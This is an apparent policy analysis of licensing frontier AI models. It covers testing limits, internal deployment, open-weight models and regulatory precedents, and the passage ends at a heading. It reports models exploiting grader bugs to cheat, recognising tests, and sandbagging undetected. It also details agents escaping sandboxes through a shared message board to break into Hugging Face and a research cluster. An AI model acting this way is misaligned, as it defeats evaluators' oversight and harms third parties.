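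Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so a regulator that keeps last year's limit will underestimate the newest models most. Extra tokens help on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as hacking, but did little on a set of medical questions. Tokens also become cheaper over time, so a regulator might license a model after correctly finding that an attack costs too much for most criminals, only for that to be untrue a year later.

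Tests become less useful as models improve. By May 2026 the latest models almost always completed the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite, which would take a person up to 12 hours. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the models failed too rarely for UK AISI to calculate how long a task they could manage. UK AISI kept the limit partly so that it could still compare models, even though the limit understates what all of them can do.

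Cheating distorts results in the other direction. METR, a nonprofit organisation that measures AI abilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. Sol exploited bugs in the test software more often than any public model that METR had tried in the same set-up, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time in three ways:

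| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A licensing agency would also often have an unclear result of its own and a clearer one from the applicant.

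Sol is not unusual. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the tests covered five models, with 475 runs for each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore reads the records of its tests by hand, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It warns that evaluators may not have time for this checking if companies release models faster.

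A small token budget makes a dangerous model look safe in testing, and a safe model can look dangerous if evaluators don't notice that it cheated. A regulator can't count on the two errors cancelling out, because they may affect different models.

### Models that recognise a test

A regulator will also want to know how a model behaves when nobody has told it to do harm. This is hard to measure because a model may behave better when it realises it is being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found low rates of deception. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo could not rule out that the low rates were partly due to the model's awareness of the tests.

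The problem was worse with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Ivanov, quoting Anthropic's system card on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model recognised tests so often that Apollo could not properly assess its alignment (whether it reliably does what its developer intends). A regulator with a deadline would have had to decide whether an inconclusive assessment was a reason to refuse authorisation.

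Evaluators can make tests more realistic, and an automated tester can rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model appears to detect the test. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, which presumably give fewer clues that the model is being tested than an invented scenario would. But models are also getting better at finding such clues. In April 2026 UK AISI described an agent that it had confined to a test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified it by name and worked out who one of the operators was.

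A model might also hide an ability by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without being detected, and that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. They are good evidence that Astra can deceive an evaluator, but much weaker evidence that it would do so unprompted.

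METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. That is reasonable for a researcher, but it would be very hard to write into a licence, because a developer can hardly plan for a regulator that treats both a bad result and a suspiciously good one as grounds for refusal. The regulator would need other evidence, such as the training record, to decide whether the model was behaving better or hiding its misconduct.

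### When evaluators disagree

On 3 September, the day of release, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks. On 28 September, 25 days later, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.) Both findings could be correct, since a model can improve in most situations and get worse in one. But a regulator with only OpenAI's results on 3 September would have had little reason to ask about supply-chain attacks.

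OpenAI also revised the system card after release. On 9 September it added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting, and on 22 September it corrected some medical scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. A regulator that had to rule on release day would have used a version that OpenAI changed twice within three weeks. OpenAI was right to make the corrections, though, and medical scores would probably not decide a licence.

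Evaluators who agree on the facts can also disagree about how serious they are. By Anthropic's account, CAISI rated Fable 5's safeguards as extraordinarily strong, while the Amazon researchers who got around them alarmed the White House. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the government took it offline, but its work had little influence on the decision.

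It is hard to say how often evaluators would agree if they worked separately. The two institutes assessed Kimi K3 jointly, so neither checked the other's results. Private evaluators usually depend on the company for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that public claims about AI safety still come entirely from companies' own tests or from assessors they choose. A statute could at least guarantee the regulator access and the right to publish.

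### What errors would mean for 20 models

Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year and two are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the regulator will hold 1.6 dangerous models and release 0.4, and will hold 1.8 of the 18 safe models.

This test is fairly good, but slightly more than half of the models the regulator holds are safe, so any company whose model is held could truthfully say that it is probably harmless. If the test's errors are independent, there is also a 36% chance that it misses at least one of the two dangerous models.

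The regulator can make the test stricter by holding back models on weaker evidence. The rates in this table are invented, but any single test involves a similar trade-off.

| Pass mark | Share of dangerous models caught | Share of safe models flagged | Dangerous models released | Safe models held | Chance that a dangerous model gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 3% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 64% |
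| Original | 80% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 0.1 | 5.4 | 10% |

Moving from the original mark to the strict one stops another 0.3 dangerous models and holds another 3.6 safe ones, or 12 safe models for each dangerous one. The strict mark is therefore worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does, on average, more than 12 times as much harm as holding a safe one. If a catastrophe does 10,000 times as much harm as a month's delay, and a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing one, the ratio is 100, well above 12. The strict mark is not worthwhile if the chance is instead one in 1,000, or if a hold usually lasts a year.

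Adding a second evaluator could work better than setting a stricter mark. Suppose two teams each have the original error rates and make their mistakes independently, and the regulator holds any model that either team flags. The regulator would catch 96% of dangerous models and flag 19% of safe ones, so it would release fewer dangerous models than it would with the stricter mark and hold only 3.4 safe ones. But real evaluators' mistakes probably overlap. If both teams set the token budget too low, or the model recognises both of their tests, they will miss the same danger.

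No regulator knows its error rates, because to measure them it would need to test models it already knew were safe or dangerous. Researchers can create a partial substitute by having one team build models that hide an ability while another team tries to identify them. UK AISI used such an exercise in December 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. A licensing agency ought to run these exercises regularly and publish how often its testers fail.

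### Money, staff and the length of the queue

By October 2026 the Trump administration had changed CAISI's name to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's remit, which covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risk, but not loss of control.

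The centre's often-quoted budget of $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan, according to IFP, a think tank that estimated the cost of the centre's work in May 2026. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which probably explains why ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the budget at $10 million a year in November. That is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would be around $80 million.

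IFP estimates that the centre could do a minimal version of its job for $26 million a year and all of it for $84 million. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Neither organisation estimated the cost of a licensing agency, which would also need lawyers and staff to handle appeals.

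IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, and adds 10% for overheads and then 18% for contractors and computing. On those figures, $15 million would pay for roughly 33 people and $10 million for about 22, including managers and support staff.

OpenAI released six models in under 11 weeks in 2026: three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, Astra on 3 September and two smaller GPT-6 models by 22 September. A regulator could review closely related models together, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does, so it would plausibly have 30 covered releases a year to review across the whole industry.

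If a regulator reviewed 30 releases a year and each review took 30 days, it would have about 2.5 reviews under way at any time, on average. If each review needed 12 people (three each for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and safeguards), this work would occupy about 30 people. That is nearly everyone $15 million can pay for, so almost nobody would be left to design new tests.

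Companies often release models close together in response to a rival, but even if releases came at random, five or more would be under review at once about 10% of the time. Four teams, or 48 people, could handle the workload the rest of the time. They would cost roughly $22 million on IFP's assumptions, excluding the agency's other expenses.

IFP expects the cost of designing tests to fall after the first few years, because a finished set can run for many years before it needs major changes. UK AISI's experience with its cyber suite suggests otherwise. A regulator should probably budget for a permanent design team about as large as the one that runs the tests.

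The institutes' past output gives some idea of what is feasible. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST. UK AISI tested over 30 models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Thirty thorough reviews a year would be about twice that pace. However, these totals don't show which evaluations were quick runs of standard tests and which were month-long investigations.

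A review can be much faster than 30 days if the regulator accepts less certainty. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release and four days before the developer planned to publish the weights. They ran only a selection of cyber tests, and their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks. That was enough to place Kimi K3 well behind the best American models, but it would not have been enough to license a model at the frontier, where a small error could matter a great deal.

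More money wouldn't solve all of CAISI's problems. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In October the government planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News found critics who feared the move would politicise the centre's findings, and others who hoped it would bring the centre more influence and money.

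The centre has also published less. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House's national cyber director and the head of its science and technology office, calling for the centre to resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre did publish its work on Kimi K3, but outsiders can't judge the quality of tests it doesn't publish.

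Finally, testers need secure facilities because they must let models try dangerous things. In July 2026 UK AISI gave models internet access and switched off their developers' filters to see what a capable attacker could do with them. Across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, according to the institute's paper as quoted by Willison (2026). The institute knows of no resulting harm and has since tightened its security. A new regulator would also have to pay for secure facilities before its first review.

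### Starting before the model is finished

A regulator could save time by placing its own evaluators inside the companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. They could test unfinished versions during the last two months of development, so that approving the final one would delay release by perhaps a week instead of a month. The work would still take 30 people, six at each of the roughly five frontier laboratories that Khan counts, but they would do most of it before the model was finished.

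Embedded evaluators could also answer questions that outside testers can't. METR wants to know whether successive rounds of training make models behave better or only make them better at evading the company's monitoring. It considers this impossible to check in an ordinary test before release, because the check requires deep access to internal systems. Someone inside could compare versions, read incident reports and ask the engineers what they changed after each incident.

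Evaluators would still need to test in the final week, because developers often add safety training and filters late. An evaluator who had approved an earlier version would need to repeat the most important tests on the version customers will use. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a version without some of its safeguards. Access to both is a sensible minimum for any reviewer.

Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for years may come to share their optimism, or may hope for a job there. The regulator could rotate them every year and have a separate team that has never worked at the company make the final recommendation. That team would know the model less well, so embedding evaluators would save less time.

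American evaluators are unlikely to be allowed to work inside the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3. For foreign models, the regulator would usually have to work from outside, with whatever access the developer offered. If the developer published the weights without applying for a licence, the review would start only once the model was available for anyone to download.

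## Which dangers arise before release or outside the rules

A review at release can prevent only the harm that release would cause. By then, employees may have used the model for months, a thief may have copied it, or the model may have escaped from its test environment. After release, a customer can give the model tools that the regulator never tested it with, and anyone can download a similar model from a company that never applied for a licence.

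### Use inside the company

Companies use their best models before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Employees sometimes work with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests. An internal model may also have access that no customer would get, for example to the company's code, training systems and security controls.

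An employee could misuse an unreleased model, perhaps for a foreign government, or the model could do harm on its own. Sabotage would be especially hard to notice when AI helps build its successor. A model that writes training data or grades its successor's answers could pass a fault on to later models, and a regulator who tested only the finished successor might never find it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the public should care about internal use even if every released model is safe, because companies use internal models to build later products.

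Some models may never come up for review. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but neither company denied in its published reply that the stronger models existed. An Anthropic mathematician had also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so at least one such model was very capable.

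In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear view on whether laboratories would release models capable of AI research. Ten expected laboratories to keep them internal, and four expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. A regulator who licensed only releases would then review only the cheaper models.

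Existing laws regulate internal use mainly through documentation and reporting. California and New York require large developers to explain how they manage its risks and to send officials regular summaries. Developers must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not constrain a company that never released its model.

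### The escape from OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The trouble began during training. OpenAI runs its agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. It let them install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. On 12 May an agent left a note on this service asking others for a missing file. Agents that were supposed to work alone began using the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in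 early July didn't realise what had caused it. They had rebuilt the service by 8 July, and the agents set up a new message board the same day.

The agents were by then taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. They found passwords that Hugging Face users had exposed online, combined them with previously unknown flaws, and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Some agents refused to take part. Most of the others already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the grading software required more.

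Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later. In the meantime, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI had run the test without its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the system it had in July might have done worse.

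A day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that a different unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also got out of internal tests.

A licence for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and might have made a similar incident more likely. The agents escaped during a capability evaluation, a kind of test that a licensing agency would require. A law that requires more of these tests also needs rules on how to contain the agents being tested.

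### Permission to use a model or to train it

Some supporters of regulation want checks to start earlier. ARI and its allies asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and the draft SAFE AI Act would require it. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would report on internal use every six months. That is probably not often enough, since only 60 days passed between the first note on OpenAI's message board and the commands on Hugging Face's servers.

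Requiring approval before internal use is difficult in practice, because a company must run a model to test it. OpenAI was still training and testing its research model when the agents escaped, so a rule that took effect when employees put a model to work might not have applied. It would be better to license what the model may do. A company could let any model write code in a sealed sandbox, but would need permission before letting it reach the internet, start training runs or change security settings. This would delay every project that needed such access, including safety research. Internal models also change continuously, as Kwon and Casper stress, so there is no obvious date for a review.

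A licence to train would cover the behaviour that OpenAI's team saw in May. The regulator could make monitoring a condition of training, as OpenAI now does for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools. Such regulation could be expensive and slow development. OpenAI reported significant cost and delays from its own response, in which it paused some training, moved staff to security work and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

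A compulsory wait before every training run would routinely cause a similar loss. Suppose a company trains three generations of models a year and waits a month for permission each time. It loses three months a year to a rival that never waits, so a four-month lead disappears in 16 months. The loss would be smaller if the rival depended on copying the leader. A regulator could avoid most of this loss by licensing the company to train for as long as it kept up its monitoring and security, instead of making it apply before each run.

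### Whether delay widens the gap

Requiring approval can also increase developers' advantage over everyone else. Anthropic used Mythos for six weeks before it was ready for release. If a company did the same and then waited 30 days for officials, it would have the model for more than ten weeks before its customers did. If the regulator refused permission, the company might keep using the model internally indefinitely. Its engineers could use it to build a successor while hospitals, universities and smaller companies had only weaker models.

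Delaney and colleagues warn that a wider gap between internal and released models would make the internal models more dangerous, less visible and more attractive to thieves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also mentions the concern that power could become concentrated inside the laboratories.

This is a good objection to a rule that covers only release and starts the review when the company is ready to sell. It is much weaker if the review starts when internal use does, because a 30-day review would fit inside the six weeks the company was taking anyway. The law could also require an examination of internal use whenever release is refused. Employees are fewer and better known than customers, so misuse is less likely inside the company, but the internal version may have fewer safeguards and far more access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills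 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Under this second rule, a company could lose the use of its best research tool. Requiring companies to report what their internal models can do and what they use them for would be less of a burden, and officials would at least know how large the gap was. Dropping the idea of approval wouldn't close the gap, since the companies in Mills's report were holding models back even though no law required a licence.

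### Stolen and copied models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards or a regulator's permission. The evidence from 2026 shows how far an intruder might get, but does not show that anyone has stolen a frontier model. OpenAI's agents reached the passwords and keys for its cloud systems. OpenAI does not report that they took any weights, but it later quarantined the research model's weights and tightened access to those of other models.

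Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model would be no easier for outsiders to steal than a released one, and perhaps harder. They worry more about employees and contractors who already have access. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2024 that security should become stricter as models become more capable. In practice this means vetting staff, limiting who can access the weights and recording what they do, all of which slows researchers down. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. A regulator could make such measures a condition of release, but the weights need protection as soon as they exist.

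A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw that the security company Xint reported in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. In a demonstration rather than an actual theft, researchers used the flaw to move one model's reasoning to another, which could make distillation cheaper. This risk gives some support to requiring approval before release, because a rival can't easily distil a model that the public can't use.

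### Changes after approval

A regulator tests a model with particular tools, instructions and limits on computing, and any of these can change the next day. UK AISI's cyber tests showed that a larger token budget alone can greatly extend what a model can do. In OpenAI's incident, the agents mainly responsible were using extremely large amounts of reasoning. A licence based on tests with ChatGPT's standard set-up would have been a poor guide to how those agents behaved without it.

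Users also discover abilities that the developer missed. Anderljung and colleagues write that researchers had used GPT-3 for nine months before anyone found how effective it was to ask the model to think step by step. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove safeguards as well as add skills. Anderljung and colleagues cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200.

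Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks each change should prompt a reassessment of what the model can do and which tools it can use. The law is much vaguer. Kwon and Casper found that the EU requires a new assessment after a "material" change but lets the developer decide what is material. California and New York don't specify which changes require a new disclosure between regular reports.

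If a model's first review takes 30 days, and the same team then spends a week reviewing each of three major changes for renewed approval, the regulator's workload rises by about 70%. The regulator could reduce this by writing limits into the original licence, such as a list of tools and a maximum amount of computing per task. The developer could change anything within the limits and would apply again only to exceed them. Developers would then have a reason to ask for generous limits, so the first review would have to test the model at the highest limits requested.

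### Open-weight models from abroad

The best open-weight models come from China, and an American licensing rule can't make a Chinese company delay a release. How much this matters depends on how far these models are behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

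The lag is longer for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gives six to seven months in October. CAISI estimated in the spring that one Chinese model lagged by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

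| Estimate | Ability | Model or group | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
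| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers prepare for tests they can see. A fair estimate of the lag for December 2026 is three or four months in general ability and about six in hacking. The lag behind unreleased models is longer, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

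The US government suspended Fable 5 in June. By 4 November, less than five months after Fable's release, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's measure of general ability. Kimi may still be worse than Fable at hacking, but open-weight models can already do real damage. Epoch AI reported in October that one such model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

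The safeguards on these models do little to stop a determined user. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. Defenders benefit from open weights too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

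Congress could ban American cloud companies from hosting unapproved models, but this would mostly inconvenience law-abiding customers, since criminals could run the models on computers elsewhere. An international agreement would do more if China joined it.

Without one, a US refusal only delays the danger. UK AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders who have the best closed models can prepare. For a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack, a regulator should expect a delay of about six months, or perhaps somewhat longer if rivals can't distil the model. A refusal that also kept the model from hospitals and software companies would waste most of that time.

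### Smaller models that catch up

Developers also learn to reach the same ability with less computing power. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the abilities of frontier models within a year. An attacker can run such a model without a cloud company, so nobody else can notice the attack being planned.

Laws that define a frontier model by its training compute may not cover some highly capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. In January 2026 it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's much rougher estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 11 times as many. By these estimates, neither model reaches the FRONTIER Act's threshold of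 10²⁶ operations, and Kimi K2.5 also falls below the 10²⁵ in Anthropic's framework.

Congress could lower the threshold to 10²⁴, but the law would then cover far more models than a regulator could review in full. The regulator would have to screen most of them with a few quick tests and fully review only those that did well. Anderljung and colleagues accepted in 2024 that if smaller models came to dominate, regulators might have to pay more attention to how people use them. They supported the screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, which can stop someone from obtaining a pathogen regardless of which model helped design it.

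## How much approval would reduce catastrophic risk

Nobody has measured how far approval before release would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the effect would be hard to measure even if governments adopted the rule, because catastrophes are rare. If approval cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%, the chance of going 20 years without one would rise from 82% to 90%. Researchers could therefore learn very little about the rule's effect from 20 years without a catastrophe.

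Researchers also lack a comparison group like the patients given a placebo in a drug trial. People in most countries can soon use a model released in one of them, and a virus designed with its help could infect people in a country that had refused to license the model.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a partial solution in which forecasting models with read-only access to every laboratory's code and training runs would estimate the chance of specific disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological incident that kills a million people. Researchers would first check the forecasters' accuracy on more frequent events, such as lesser security incidents. Abaluck accepts that these forecasts could show that some action is needed but not which one. Choosing an action would require forecasting the risk again with a rule in force, and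 the answer would depend heavily on the rule's details. The basic data are also poor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to set numerical limits on expected harm but finds the evidence on biological risk too thin to support one.

### Drugs and medical devices

The best-known success of drug approval is the American refusal of thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, held back the application in the early 1960s while doctors in many other countries were prescribing the drug. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected American children at 17, and some of their mothers had taken samples of the unapproved drug that the manufacturer gave to doctors.

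Kelsey first refused to approve thalidomide because the company's evidence was inadequate, before she knew the drug caused birth defects. An official who had to prove the drug dangerous could not have refused it for that reason. This is good evidence for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it concerns one reviewer and one drug, so it doesn't show how often approval prevents a disaster.

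In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of the effects of the stricter 1962 drug law. New drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed most of the fall to the law. If the law was keeping useless drugs off the market, doctors should have become less likely to try a new drug and then abandon it, but Peltzman found little sign of this in sales figures. He concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions would.

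Critics questioned both halves of the calculation. Fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. That suggests American law did have an effect, but a smaller one than Peltzman estimated. Other critics doubted that sales show whether a drug works, since a doctor often can't tell from a few patients. The dispute is mostly about useless drugs rather than deadly ones, so it is more relevant to the drawbacks an AI licence might have than to the disasters it might prevent.

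Medical devices provide a more direct comparison, because Europe has often authorised them earlier than the United States. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined ten heart treatments involving 27 devices and found that American authorisation came three to seven years after Europe's. During that time, American patients went without the devices that worked as well as those that didn't. The wait may have made patients somewhat safer. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, the devices that Europe approved first had a higher risk of later safety alerts and recalls, but this may be because companies took their riskier devices to Europe first.

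A similar problem affects comparisons within one country. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, studied 28,556 devices that the FDA had let onto the market. Compared with devices that took an easier route, those that went through the FDA's strictest review had 2.7 times the hazard of recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The FDA reserves that review for the most dangerous devices, so these figures don't show that strict review makes devices worse. An AI regulator's record could look equally bad if it examined the most dangerous models most closely.

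Approved drugs also turn out to be harmful fairly often. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research finding that about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. It also cites a study that put a drug's chance of being withdrawn or getting a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, at 20% over 25 years. Faster approval seems to make this worse, since *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* mentions studies that link it to more safety problems afterwards.

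*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* follows 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020. The agency took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years, but only two left the market for safety reasons. Most of the others got new warnings, which help doctors use a drug more carefully. A warning on an AI model would not stop a criminal from misusing it, and the model would be obsolete after 2.2 years.

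Companies sometimes hide what they know, even from a powerful regulator. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* examines products that caused very serious reactions, and concludes that in most cases the FDA had overlooked the danger or the manufacturer had concealed it. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to inform the agency and doctors. These cases were all known failures, so we can't use them to estimate how common concealment is, but they show that large penalties don't always prevent it.

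### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

*Certified Safe*, published in 2024, calls aircraft certification remarkably successful. It counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Better certification of the airliner probably wouldn't have saved them. Passengers' safety also depends on pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators, so the safety record isn't due to certification alone.

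The American figures also leave out the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia and killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, and its own experts did not fully understand a system that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. After the first crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, less than five months after the first, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

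The FAA therefore missed the danger before approval and acted too late once it had a reasonable estimate of it. A new AI regulator would lack even the FAA's experience and agreed tests.

Nuclear licensing has a similarly mixed record. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, about a year after receiving its operating licence. But the containment building that regulators require kept most of the radiation inside. This is a reason for licences to require several layers of protection, since one may work when others fail.

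Nuclear licensing can also cause deaths if it delays reactors and power companies burn coal instead. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Economists disagree about how much of the high cost of American reactors is due to regulation rather than bad management, so nobody knows how many more lives faster licensing would have saved or how many accidents it would have allowed.

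Nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines all use approval as one of several controls. Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares these industries and finds that developers have to demonstrate safety and that inspectors return later. The industries' good safety records come from the combination of controls, so a government that required only approval before release should expect a smaller reduction in risk.

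### Where the comparison with drugs fails

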